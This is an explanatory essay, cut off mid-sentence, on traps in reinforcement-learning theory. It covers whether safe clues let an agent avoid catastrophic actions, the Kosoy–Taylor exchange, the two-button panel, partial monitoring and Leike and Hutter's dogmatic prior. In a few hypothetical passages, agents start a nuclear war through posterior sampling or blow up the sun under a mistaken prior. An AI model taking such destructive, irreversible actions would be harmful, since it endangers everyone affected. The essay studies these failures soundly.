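# Whether evidence elsewhere in the environment rules out traps once an agent has learned how the world works

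## What a trap is and what the claim about clues says

In the theory of learning agents, a trap is an action that permanently destroys a substantial part of the long-term value an agent could attain. An agent cannot safely identify traps by trial and error, because trying one causes the loss. Yet people avoid many fatal actions they have never tried, and one explanation is that they find evidence about those actions in safe places. For example, instead of drinking from an unmarked bottle, a person can smell the contents, test a drop and look up the result. Some writers on learning agents claim more generally that an agent that understands much of its world will usually have found evidence, somewhere safe, that settles whether an untried action is a trap. Others answer that some worlds contain no such evidence, and that when an agent does avoid traps, its initial assumptions may be the reason.

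Parts of the claim appear in papers on learning theory and in a 2018 online exchange, chiefly between the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, but no single paper states the whole claim. The versions differ enough that the terms need careful definition.

### Agents, hypotheses and regret

On each turn, an agent picks an action and then receives an observation. The tutorial essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines an environment as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation after every history of actions and observations. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and it holds a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a complete account of how the environment responds to every sequence of actions, including sequences the agent will never carry out. For example, a hypothesis about a kitchen covers what happens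 when someone pushes a fork into the socket, even if no one ever does.

The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it has observed anything, and its posterior is the updated set after it accounts for its observations.

Suppose each turn also brings a reward between 0 and 1. An agent that goes on forever would collect an infinite total whether it did well or only moderately well, so theorists discount later rewards. They multiply a reward $n$ turns ahead by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and scale the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

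$$V = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n$$

This is the value of a course of action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent cares about roughly the next hundred turns, and with $\gamma = 0.9999$ about the next ten thousand. Much of the theory concerns what happens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the agent cares about an ever longer future.

Regret is the value an agent would have got by knowing the true environment from the start, minus the value it gets. An agent that starts out ignorant normally has some regret. For example, an agent that spends thirty turns finding out which of several slot machines pays best loses some value on those turns, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. A prior is learnable when some policy (strictly, one policy for each $\gamma$) brings the average regret to zero as the horizon grows, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability. The essay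 gives a theorem that, for countably many hypotheses, each with prior probability above zero, the average regret goes to zero exactly when the regret under every hypothesis does.

A prior over slot machines is always learnable, because a bad pull wastes only that pull. The essay's rule of thumb is that a set of hypotheses is learnable if no mistake made in a short period does too much harm under any of them, a condition that traps violate.

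### What makes an action a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. In the starting state, the agent earns 1 on every turn for as long as it takes action $a$. If it takes action $b$, it moves to the other state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Always taking $a$ has a value of 1, while taking $b$ on the first turn has a value of at most $1-\gamma$, which goes to 0 as $\gamma$ goes to 1. The loss from taking $b$ therefore grows as $\gamma$ rises, whereas the loss from a mistake the agent can recover from shrinks. For example, wasting the first fifty turns loses about 40 per cent of the total value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and half of one per cent at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

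Kosoy's formal definition rests on that contrast. For each available action, it uses the greatest value the agent can still get afterwards, in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to 1. The actions with the highest limit do not enter traps, and all others do. In the 2018 exchange she said that, to a first approximation, a trap is an action that loses long-term value in expectation. An action with one chance in a hundred of permanent ruin, and otherwise no lasting effect, loses a hundredth of the long-term value in expectation, so it counts as a trap just as an action that makes ruin certain does.

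Kosoy's definition of a trap depends on whether an action lowers the value of the life that remains, not on whether the action can be reversed. Striking a match is irreversible, but it isn't a trap under this definition because the life that remains is worth as much as before. One participant in the discussion had taken a trap to be any set of states with no way out, and saw a conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which a disordered world does not return to order. That reading is too broad, since it would make even striking a match a trap.

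She replied by bringing up the heat death of the universe, the final state of uniform disorder in which nothing more can happen. If every course of action ends there, they all have the same limit and tie for best, so nothing is a trap under the definition.

That verdict is right for heat death, but the same reasoning implies that nothing else is a trap either. Suppose the world ends on turn 100,000 whatever the agent does, with rewards of 0 from then on. An agent that walks off a cliff on turn 1 gets almost nothing. An agent that lives as well as possible until the end gets $1-\gamma^{100{,}000}$, but that also goes to 0 as $\gamma$ goes to 1, because the agent puts nearly all its weight on the time after the end. So in the limit, even the cliff doesn't count as a trap. Kosoy avoids this by holding $\gamma$ fixed. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the long life is worth practically 1 and walking off the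 cliff loses nearly all of that, while the unavoidable end, a hundred horizons away, still gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. At a fixed discount rate, then, a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. Kosoy rightly calls this notion "fuzzy". The mathematics doesn't determine what fraction counts as substantial, and the fifty wasted turns are a large loss if the horizon is short but a small one if it is long.

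Researchers who prove bounds on regret have mostly avoided the problem of traps. Kosoy writes that they either assume an environment without traps or divide time into episodes. In the episodic approach, either the world resets after each episode, or regret is measured only on what the agent does next, taking earlier disasters as given. Neither approach helps a surgeon or the operator of an irreplaceable spacecraft. She concludes that nothing can overcome the problem without prior knowledge about the environment.

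However, a learnable prior can still include environments with traps. Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that a prior with a single hypothesis is learnable no matter how many traps the hypothesized environment contains, because the agent knows from the start where they are. Learnability fails when the agent doesn't know where the traps are and has no safe way to find out, as when one of two buttons is fatal and nothing indicates which.

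### How a clue works

A variant of the two-state example gives the agent something to gain. The agent starts in a room where it earns ½ each turn, with a door it can go through once. Beyond the door, it earns 0 per turn forever under the trap hypothesis and 1 per turn forever under the treasure hypothesis. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. If it stays, its regret is ½ in the treasure world, and if it goes through at once, its regret is about ½ in the trap world. The average regret is about ¼ either way, and a longer horizon does not reduce it, so the prior is not learnable.

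Now put a lamp in the room that flashes green or red on every turn. On the treasure hypothesis two flashes in three are green, and on the trap hypothesis one in three. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has a convenient form for two rival hypotheses and a piece of evidence $e$:

$$\frac{P(\text{trap}\mid e)}{P(\text{treasure}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{trap})}{P(\text{treasure})}\times\frac{P(e\mid \text{trap})}{P(e\mid \text{treasure})}$$

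The posterior odds of a trap equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is a trap divided by its probability if there isn't. A green flash has a likelihood ratio of ⅓ to ⅔, so it halves the odds of a trap, and a red one doubles them. Once the agent has seen ten more green flashes than red, the odds of a trap are 1 to 1,024. If the door leads to treasure, reaching that margin takes about thirty turns on average. Waiting thirty turns lowers the value by about 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0015 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. As the horizon grows, the agent can watch for longer without losing much value and make the risk of error as small as it likes, so its average regret goes to zero. The lamp therefore makes the prior learnable without the agent having to touch the door.

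Suppose instead that the lamp flashes green half the time under both hypotheses. Each flash then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million flashes leave the odds unchanged. More generally, the likelihood ratio for a history is the product of the ratios for its single observations. The agent's own choices cancel out because the agent chooses based on what it has seen, which is the same under either hypothesis. If two hypotheses about the door gave equal probability to everything the agent observed, they therefore keep their prior odds exactly, however long the agent has studied and whatever else it has learned, even all of chemistry.

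A clue is an observation that the agent can get without taking the suspect action and whose probability differs between the trap hypothesis and its rivals, so that the likelihood ratio is not 1. A ratio of 0.9 barely changes the odds of a trap, but forty-four such clues in a row cut them about a hundredfold. A ratio above 1 makes the trap more probable. A clue is always relative to particular rivals, so an observation that is strong evidence against a trap on one theory of the door may not count against another theory of the same trap.

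Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses that the agent already holds. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the truth is not among them. An agent keeps receiving messages in Morse code that promise a long run of reward if it continues a costly action until some later turn. Each time the promise fails, a new message makes another. For certain priors, even an agent that maximizes expected value under its own prior obeys for a sizeable share of its life, because every hypothesis it holds other than "the message is true" made the message very improbable. The likelihood ratios are large, and they all favor the false hypothesis that the message is true. The example needs a contrived prior, as the essay later notes, but it shows that abundant evidence does not make up for lacking the right hypothesis.

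### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that every trap hypothesis has a safe test that would expose it. In 2018 Kosoy tentatively suggested a condition on priors that comes close to this. Under that condition, studying the region where the agent starts, meaning the states among which it can move back and forth, is enough to determine the entire environment. She did not assert that our world satisfies the condition, and she noted that a very broad class of priors does, with no criterion for choosing among them.

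The condition is strong, as Kosoy illustrates by comparing analytic functions with computer programs. An analytic function, such as the sine, is so regular that its exact values on any small interval determine it everywhere else. A computer program can contain an "if" clause that makes it behave normally until someone opens the door and differently afterwards. Running the program with the door shut never reveals the clause. The safe-test version relies on the world resembling the sine curve where it matters, and on the agent measuring well, because small errors on the interval can become enormous far away from it. This version cannot hold for a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, including those with "if" clauses. Kosoy's starting point is that the collection of all environments is unlearnable.

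On a more modest version of the claim, some trap hypotheses survive everything the agent can safely learn, but their combined probability is small. This version has no single author. The closest concept in the theory is learnability, since a policy whose average regret is close to zero can fall into traps only on hypotheses whose combined probability is very small. Most people would probably take a similar view of the "if" clauses. They give little credence to the hypothesis that the next match will set fire to the sky, although nobody has refuted it.

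But the probability of a trap may be low for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If the odds of a trap were one to a million beforehand and every likelihood ratio since has been 1, the odds are still one to a million, entirely because of the prior. How low the odds must be also depends on the stakes. If the suspect action would gain $G$ when harmless and lose $L$ when it is a trap, it is worth taking only when the odds of a trap are below $G/L$. In the room with the door, gain and loss are equal, so the threshold is even odds. If staying in the room already earned 0.999 a turn, the agent should move only if the odds of a trap were below 1 to 999.

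In the remaining version of the claim, the agent gets the knowledge it needs before it reaches the trap. Kosoy posed this as a question, asking what kind of environments consistently let an agent learn enough to deal with a trap "before you arrive at the trap". This condition is easier to satisfy than the safe-test version in one respect, because the agent only has to identify the traps it is about to meet. It is harder in another, because the agent has to learn in time. A lamp that takes thirty flashes to read is no help if the floor tips the agent through the door on turn five. Kosoy sketched one way to meet the condition, in which each layer of the world becomes safe to explore once the agent has studied the layer before it.

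Taylor also doubted that the idea adds anything new. Its assumption that knowledge comes in time concerns a whole prior, not any particular environment, and it was not clear to her that this amounts to more than assuming that the prior is learnable. If it does not, the claim explains how agents avoid traps by assuming that the traps are avoidable. She did not object to the research question, but she expected our world to fall outside the favourable class, and she disagreed that algorithms which can handle only that class are safe to run here.

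Kosoy's doubt seems right when the claim is stated in general terms. Answering it requires specific cases in which we can say what the clue is, meaning which observation, available where and when, has a different probability if the action is a trap.

### Two ways of being wrong

An agent can err by taking an action that is a trap or by refusing one that is harmless. Discussions of safety focus on the first error, but both add to regret, and in the room with the door they add the same amount. An agent that steps into a trap learns the truth at once but can do nothing with it. An agent that refuses a harmless action can still use a later clue, but refusing produces no evidence about the action, so the agent may go on refusing forever if no safe clue exists. Avoiding traps is therefore weak support for the claim, since an agent that never does anything new also avoids them. For the claim to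 hold, evidence has to identify harmless actions as well as fatal ones.

Eight cases test different parts of the claim. In the two-button panel, the agent has no clues, only its prior. The unlifted arm and the exploded sun concern beliefs that no safe observation can shift, and what an agent loses by refusing to act when it doesn't need to. The agent that has to try everything shows what happens to caution when a guarantee of eventual success requires testing every action. The rover case concerns how far evidence from nearby ground applies, and the adviser case concerns whether someone else's knowledge can replace clues the agent lacks. For particle colliders, cosmic rays provide a natural clue. Bomb tests and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, test timing, and the record of evolution and human history bears on whether knowledge tends to come first in our world.

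## Two buttons and no way to tell them apart

In their 2018 exchange, Kosoy gave Taylor the case of an agent at a panel with two buttons, A and B. One button sends the agent to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the agent can't find out which is which without pressing one. If it has pressed neither after a minute, it goes to Hell anyway. Its two hypotheses are environment X, where button A leads to Heaven, and environment Y, where button B does.

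Learning theorists had used such pairs for years. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the computer scientist Marcus Hutter with one from 2005. In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, the two actions are saying a prayer and cursing, and cursing once sends the agent to Hell permanently.

### Half the value at any horizon

Suppose Heaven pays 1 on every turn and Hell pays 0. An agent that knew the environment would press the right button at once and get a value of 1. An ignorant agent presses A with probability $p$, presses B with probability $q$, and otherwise lets the minute run out. Its regret is at least $1-p$ in X and at least $1-q$ in Y, so with even odds its average regret is at least

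$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12(1-q)=1-\frac{p+q}{2}\ \ge\ \tfrac12,$$

because $p+q$ cannot exceed 1. An agent that presses something immediately gets exactly ½, whether it tosses a coin or always presses A. The discount factor $\gamma$ does not appear in the bound, so a longer horizon doesn't help, and the pair is not learnable. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, give the same result for total reward. Over $T$ turns, no algorithm has an expected regret below $T/2$, even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is the good one. An agent can thus understand nearly all of its world and still be helpless at the panel.

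The odds can also be uneven. If the agent gives X a probability of 0.99, it should press A, and its average regret is 0.01 at every horizon. Strictly speaking, this prior is not learnable either, because the regret never vanishes. The agent can expect to do well only because of its prior.

### Adding a sign

Suppose an arrow above the panel points to the Heaven button 80 per cent of the time, whichever button that is. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, so the arrow moves the agent's odds from even to four to one in favour of the button it points to. An agent that follows the arrow presses the wrong button one time in five, and its average regret falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

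More arrows help if their errors are independent. The majority of five is wrong when at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058.$$

With thirteen arrows the figure is about 0.7 per cent. If the agent can read as many as it likes, the error goes to zero and the pair becomes learnable, as it did with the lamp.

But suppose the same installer copied all five arrows from one plan, and misread the plan in one panel out of five. The arrows always agree, and the majority is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. An agent that took the arrows for independent would calculate odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, that they were right, when the correct odds are still 4 to 1. In an intermediate case, the installer misreads the plan in one panel out of ten, which makes every arrow in that panel wrong, and otherwise each arrow fails independently one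 time in nine. Each arrow is right 80 per cent of the time, but the majority of five is wrong about 11 per cent of the time, and no number of arrows brings the error below 10 per cent.

The agent also needs grounds for the 80 per cent figure. An agent that has never seen anyone press a button may not know whether arrows mark Heaven or Hell. If it thinks both conventions are equally likely, an arrow pointing at A has probability ½ in both X and Y, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The arrow becomes a clue only once the agent has learned elsewhere how arrows relate to buttons, for instance by watching people use other panels. Such general knowledge can help only if arrows follow the same convention here as elsewhere.

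### What the deadline does

Suppose it takes fifteen seconds to read an arrow. The agent has time to read three and press a button, and the majority of three is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. If a reading takes forty seconds, the agent can read only one arrow and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If it takes ninety seconds, the agent has to guess, even if there are a thousand excellent arrows on the wall.

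Unlike with the lamp, a longer horizon doesn't help here, because the agent still has only a minute, which is time for only five independent readings. The average regret stays near 0.058 however far ahead the agent looks, so the pair is not learnable even though good clues exist.

The deadline also stops an agent with no clue from refusing to press a button and standing in front of the panel forever. Without the deadline, if standing there gave a reward of $s$ per turn, refusing would have a regret of $1-s$ in both environments, while pressing would have an average regret of ½. Refusing would be better whenever $s$ was above ½, but its regret would be zero only at $s=1$, when standing there is as rewarding as Heaven.

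### A coin inside the world

Kosoy then changed the example so that a fair coin inside the world decides which button leads to Heaven. The agent now needs only one hypothesis, which includes the coin. Under that hypothesis each button has a value of ½ and no policy can do better, so an agent that presses either one at once has zero regret. Neither button is a trap, and the prior is learnable. Kosoy concluded that there is no trap, but by her own definition waiting out the minute is still one, since it has a value of 0. The agent knows this and can avoid it.

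Yet the agent still ends up in Hell half the time, and it sees and does exactly what it did before. Only the standard of comparison has changed. With two hypotheses, regret compares the agent with someone who knows which button is good. With one, it compares the agent with someone who knows that the coin is fair but not how it fell. For a policy $\pi$ with expected value $V(\pi)$, the two regrets are

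$$R_{\text{two}}=\tfrac12V^*_X+\tfrac12V^*_Y-V(\pi),\qquad R_{\text{one}}=V^*_{\text{mix}}-V(\pi),$$

where $V^*$ is the best value attainable in the environment named. They differ by what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. That is $1-0.5=0.5$ for the bare panel and $1-0.8=0.2$ for the panel with one arrow. The difference doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the same policy is best on both accounts.

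Kosoy makes the general point in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that expected value depends only on the average of all the hypotheses, whereas regret also depends on how the prior divides that average into separate hypotheses. She calls uncertainty about which hypothesis is true epistemic, and uncertainty from chance within a hypothesis aleatoric. Whether a button is a trap therefore depends partly on how someone divides uncertainty between these two kinds.

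This is a problem for the claim about clues. A natural rule would count something as a separate hypothesis only if a safe observation could reveal it, and treat the rest as chance. But that would make the claim empty, because every trap the agent doesn't know about would have a clue by definition. Kosoy suggests using a measure called sophistication, which separates the structured part of a description from its random part. She doesn't want to blame an agent for not knowing a random password that it could find only by trying every possibility. The bare panel resembles a one-bit password with a single attempt, so under her rule we probably wouldn't blame the agent here either, though it would still go to Hell half the time.

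### Ruling out the panel or giving up the guarantee

Kosoy and Taylor drew opposite lessons from the original panel. Kosoy wanted a guarantee that regret vanishes in every environment the agent considers. That class of environments can't contain both X and Y, so at least one must be excluded, and treating the buttons alike means excluding both. Kosoy asked Taylor what assumption could exclude them. "I don't think we should rule either of these out," Taylor replied. Taylor would instead drop the guarantee and have the agent maximize expected value under a fixed prior. She thinks such guarantees suit bounded problems and can't apply to steering a civilization.

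Kosoy has two serious reasons for keeping a guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent, one with the highest expected value under its own prior, does well on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that without some guarantee for particular environments, it is unclear why such an agent should do well in ours. Kosoy also points out that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can also design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligence works across environments, not just on average.

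But someone who faces a real panel with no clue still has an even chance of pressing the wrong button, whichever environments the theorist excludes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assumptions that researchers use to escape the problem into three kinds: the agent can recover from every error, it already knows enough to avoid disaster, or it can ask for help. Kosoy's restriction is closest to the first, which researchers often make by requiring that some course of action leads from any state to any other. This requirement excludes the panel, since nothing leads out of Hell, but it also excludes cliffs. If the theorist drops only Y, the agent can press A with no regret inside the class, but it has a regret of 1 if the world is Y. If the theorist drops both environments, the guarantee doesn't cover the panel.

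Kosoy tentatively proposed a less abrupt method in 2018, which lowers the probability of environments where the agent does badly. Leaving out a small random perturbation that she adds to the agent's policy, the new prior $\xi$ satisfies

$$\xi(\mu)\ \propto\ \xi_0(\mu)\,e^{-\beta R(\mu)},$$

where $\xi_0$ is the original prior, $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism, and $R(\mu)$ is the regret in environment $\mu$ of the policy that is best under $\xi$ itself. The equation is circular, so a solution is a prior that agrees with the behavior it produces. One solution treats the buttons alike. The agent has a regret of ½ in both X and Y, and at $\beta=10$ each loses weight by a factor of about 150 compared with environments where regret is zero. But there is also a lopsided solution. If the agent intends to press A, its regret is 0 in X and 1 in Y, so X gets about 22,000 times the weight of Y,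 and pressing A is then the best policy. A mirror-image solution favors B. In either case the agent is almost certain about the buttons without having seen anything.

Taylor called the proposal "a hack". She objected that it assumes the environment is favorable to the agent in general, rather than in the specific ways we would expect from knowing how the environment works. The lopsided solutions support her objection.

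A guarantee is also possible if regret is measured only from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent that enters Hell would then count as successful, because all actions are equally good there. Such a guarantee gives no basis for choosing between the buttons.

Taylor's approach handles the panel. With one arrow, the agent follows it and expects 0.8. With none, it presses either button and expects 0.5, the most anyone could get. The approach's weakness is its dependence on the prior. An agent might start with odds of 99 to 1 on A for no good reason. An arrow pointing at B reduces the odds to 99 to 4, so the agent still presses A. If the world is Y, it goes to Hell, though it has made no mistake by its own standards.

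Taylor said that good priors come from evolution, which tries many priors and keeps those that work. She granted that this doesn't explain why some simple prior does well in our universe, a fact that Bayesian theory can't prove had to be true.

Her approach is also hard to compute in general. In a post titled *computational complexity of rl with traps*, Kosoy reports that when traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow. This is true even if every hypothesis is deterministic. Posterior sampling, which needs less computation, picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by posterior probability, and acts as if it were true. It works well without traps, but at the panel with one arrow it presses the wrong button 32 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for an agent that follows the arrow. In an example from Taylor,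 an agent with a 5 per cent credence that nuclear war is beneficial would have a 5 per cent chance of starting one each time it drew a new hypothesis.

Taylor has the better argument about the panel. Nothing about X or Y makes them unreasonable to consider, and excluding them doesn't protect anyone. Kosoy's position is stronger as a conjecture that panels without clues are rare in our world, but we can't use the panel to test that. By 2023 her view had moved somewhat closer to Taylor's. She wrote that traps are a problem with how theorists define conventional guarantees, not with the agent.

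### The nearest theorem

In a simpler setting called partial monitoring, theorists have worked out exactly when missing feedback makes low regret impossible. A learner plays $n$ rounds against an opponent who has secretly fixed the outcome of each. In every round, the learner chooses an action, suffers a loss it doesn't see, and receives a feedback symbol. It knows in advance the loss and symbol for each combination of action and outcome. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss from playing the best single action, chosen in hindsight, in every round.

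Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, include a game that looks just like the panel. Its losses $\mathcal L$ and feedback $\Phi$, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome, are

$$\mathcal L=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner always receives the same symbol, so it learns nothing, and the opponent can make its expected regret grow in proportion to $n$.

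The general condition is global observability. Roughly, the learner must be able to estimate the difference in loss between any two actions that compete to be best, using feedback from any of the actions available. Formally, for each such pair $a$ and $b$ there must be numbers $v(c,f)$, one for each action $c$ and symbol $f$, such that for every outcome $i$

$$\sum_c v(c,\Phi_{ci})=\mathcal L_{ai}-\mathcal L_{bi}.$$

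In the game above, the symbols never change, so the left-hand side is the same for both outcomes. The right-hand side is −1 for one outcome and +1 for the other, so no such numbers exist.

A third action can fix this. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's spam-filter example, the learner can label a message as spam, label it as genuine, or answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$ and reveals the correct label. Setting $v$ to −1 and +1 for the two symbols that follow "don't know", and to 0 everywhere else, satisfies the equation. Regret then grows like $n^{2/3}$ if $c > ½$, and like $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, if $0 < c \le ½$. If $c = 0$, the learner can have no regret.

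Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every finite game falls into one of four classes. The last column below ignores constants and logarithms.

| Class | Condition | Growth of regret | Regret per round at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | None | 0 |
| Easy | Feedback from the competing actions, or from actions that blend them, is enough | $\sqrt n$ | 0.001 |
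| Hard | The learner needs feedback from other actions | $n^{2/3}$ | 0.01 |
| Hopeless | No feedback settles the difference | $n$ | Constant |

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits the older result for hopeless games to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer in 2001. That result also holds beyond finite tables of outcomes. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds the same four classes when losses depend linearly on an unknown quantity, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives matching lower bounds for a version in which losses don't have to follow a fixed probability distribution.

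Only the observability condition carries over to traps, because these games have no irreversible states. The learner has the same actions available every round, so it can test an action by taking it. If each button revealed its loss after every press, partial monitoring would class the two-button game as easy. A press on Kosoy's panel also reveals everything, but by then the agent is in Heaven or Hell permanently. For a trap, the feedback therefore has to come from a clue before the deadline. Kosoy lists extending partial monitoring to environments with changing states as an open research direction.

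## Beliefs that no safe observation can change: the unlifted arm and the exploded sun

The two-button panel had a button that really was fatal, but an agent can also believe in a trap that doesn't exist. In the 2018 exchange, Kosoy described an agent that thinks lifting its left arm could plausibly send it to hell. The agent never lifts the arm, so it never learns that nothing would have happened. She called this "Bayesian paranoia" and pointed out that the belief is a rather simple hypothesis, so a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't automatically remove it.

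Suppose the agent earns 0.9 a turn with its arm at its side, would earn 0.95 if it used the arm, and would earn 0 in hell. If it gives hell a probability of 10 per cent, lifting the arm has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, so the agent expects to earn more by keeping its arm down. It would lift the arm only if it gave hell a probability below about 5 per cent. But everything it sees with its arm down is equally probable whether or not the hell is real, so the 10 per cent never changes. Watching a thousand other people lift their arms would not change the belief either, as long as it concerned only the agent's own arm. In our world, where this hell does not exist, the agent has a regret of 0.05 a turn at every horizon.

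If one in ten of the worlds the agent might inhabit had such a hell, keeping its arm down would be the best policy. Any mistake is therefore in the 10 per cent probability the agent gives to such worlds, rather than in how it acts on that belief.

### The dogmatic prior

Even a universal prior, which gives weight to many worlds where lifting the arm is harmless, can paralyse an agent in this way, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI maximizes expected reward under a universal prior, and no computer can run it exactly.

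Their construction starts with any policy $\pi$ that a computer could carry out, however foolish, and any universal mixture $\xi$. A universal mixture is the average environment that results from weighting every computable environment by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter then define a new environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. From the agent's first departure onwards, it produces a reward of 0 forever. They combine the two into a new mixture,

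$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows, and only their ratio affects what the agent does. Since $\xi'$ still contains $\xi$, every computable environment keeps some weight, so $\xi'$ is universal too. Leike and Hutter call the result the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to $\pi$ as if to an ideology.

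Their theorem applies to any history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Let $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ be the expected value, between 0 and 1, of continuing with $\pi$ under the original mixture $\xi$. If $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal action under $\xi'$.

The proof has two steps. First, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything an obedient agent observes, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. However long the history, the agent's weights on $\nu$ and $\xi$ stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Second, the agent compares obeying with departing. Obeying has the same value in both environments, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. Departing has a value of 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most

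$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1<\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the agent gives the ordinary world a weight of about 0.001 and the dogmatic world about 0.999. Suppose obedience earns 0.01 a turn and the agent expects this, while a departure would in fact earn 1 a turn from then on. The agent values obeying at 0.01 and departing at no more than 0.001, so it obeys forever and misses 99 per cent of the reward it could have had. It would reconsider only if the expected value of obedience fell to about a thousandth of the maximum.

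In an online discussion of the result, one commenter imagined an agent of this kind that prints "I am stupid" on every turn. Its operators can stop this by giving it no reward until its expected reward falls below $\varepsilon$. But if $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the commenter pointed out, an occasional reward from a hardware fault might keep the agent printing.

The policy $\pi$ could even be the routine of a busy laboratory that runs every experiment in chemistry except one. The agent would learn a great deal, and as Leike and Hutter note, AIXI comes to predict the results of its own actions correctly. But none of that knowledge would be evidence about the missing experiment, because $\nu$ reproduces all of it. So the safe-test version of the claim about clues fails here, even though the agent understands nearly everything it can reach while following $\pi$.

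Leike and Hutter also show that for any policy $\pi$ and any margin, some universal prior brings AIXI's value within that margin of $\pi$'s value in every environment. The prior only has to make AIXI follow $\pi$ until the remaining discounted future is worth less than the margin, which takes 459 turns at $\gamma=0.99$ and a margin of 0.01.

A second construction in the paper produces the opposite failure, an agent that sees no traps at all. Suppose the agent cares only about its first $m$ turns and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define an "indifference prior" under which a hidden random bit for each turn either leaves the action alone or swaps it for the other before it reaches the world. Since the agent can't know the current turn's bit, both actions always look equally good, and it would take a disastrous action as readily as a safe one. They concede that the prior is unnatural,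 since it requires a language in which every program is longer than $m$ bits, and that it stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the language stays the same.

### Forcing the agent to learn

Several commenters looked for a way out of the dogmatic prior. One compared the agent's situation to worries that a particle accelerator might destroy the universe, but noted that physicists can make educated guesses about a dangerous experiment by running other experiments, whereas this agent has no other source of evidence. That is correct, because a physical theory normally uses the same equations for safe and dangerous experiments, so the result of a safe experiment can count against what the theory predicts for a dangerous one. In $\nu$, the hell is a separate clause unconnected to anything else the agent observes.

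The same commenter noticed that this caution isn't always bad. It would stop a person from experimenting with suicide, but also from breaking a groundless taboo. If the agent starts with a strong belief that both bring terrible punishment, its prior gives it no basis for distinguishing them.

Another commenter asked whether the agent could ignore any probability below one in a billion. Such a rule doesn't help against the dogmatic prior, because the hell has a probability close to 1. If $\varepsilon$ were less than one in a billion, it would make the agent ignore the ordinary world instead.

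A more promising proposal was a forced learning phase, in which operators override the agent's controls and make it produce a variety of outputs before it acts for itself. This works for the arm, because once the operators have lifted it and the agent has received an ordinary reward, the hypothesis that lifting it leads to hell has a probability of zero. The proposer expected all universal priors to converge if the phase lasted long enough, but granted that this would take extremely long for an unreasonable prior.

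However, the agent's new evidence depends on the operators already knowing that lifting the arm is harmless. If they are wrong, they send the agent to hell. The evidence also doesn't rule out a slightly longer hypothesis on which lifting the arm is harmless during training and fatal afterwards, since that hypothesis fits everything the agent sees in training equally well.

### The exploded sun

A commenter who doubted the proposal asked how the operators would know when they had forced the agent to explore enough. Suppose its prior gives large weight to a world indistinguishable from ours, except that lots of good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training phase can refute that belief, because the only test is to blow up the sun.

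The agent mistook the harmless act of lifting its arm for a trap. In the exploded sun example, it mistakes a trap for something very valuable, and it could lose everything as a result.

Astronomers have watched other stars explode, and physicists know what intense radiation does to living tissue. This evidence counts heavily against any theory on which exploding stars are harmless in general, but not against a theory that agrees with ordinary physics about every other star and makes an exception for our sun. That theory and ordinary physics give the same probability to every telescope image and laboratory result so far, so none of these results can distinguish them.

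Only the prior can exclude the exception. A standard way to do this is a simplicity prior, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its probability for each extra bit of length. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write down, its prior odds against ordinary physics are

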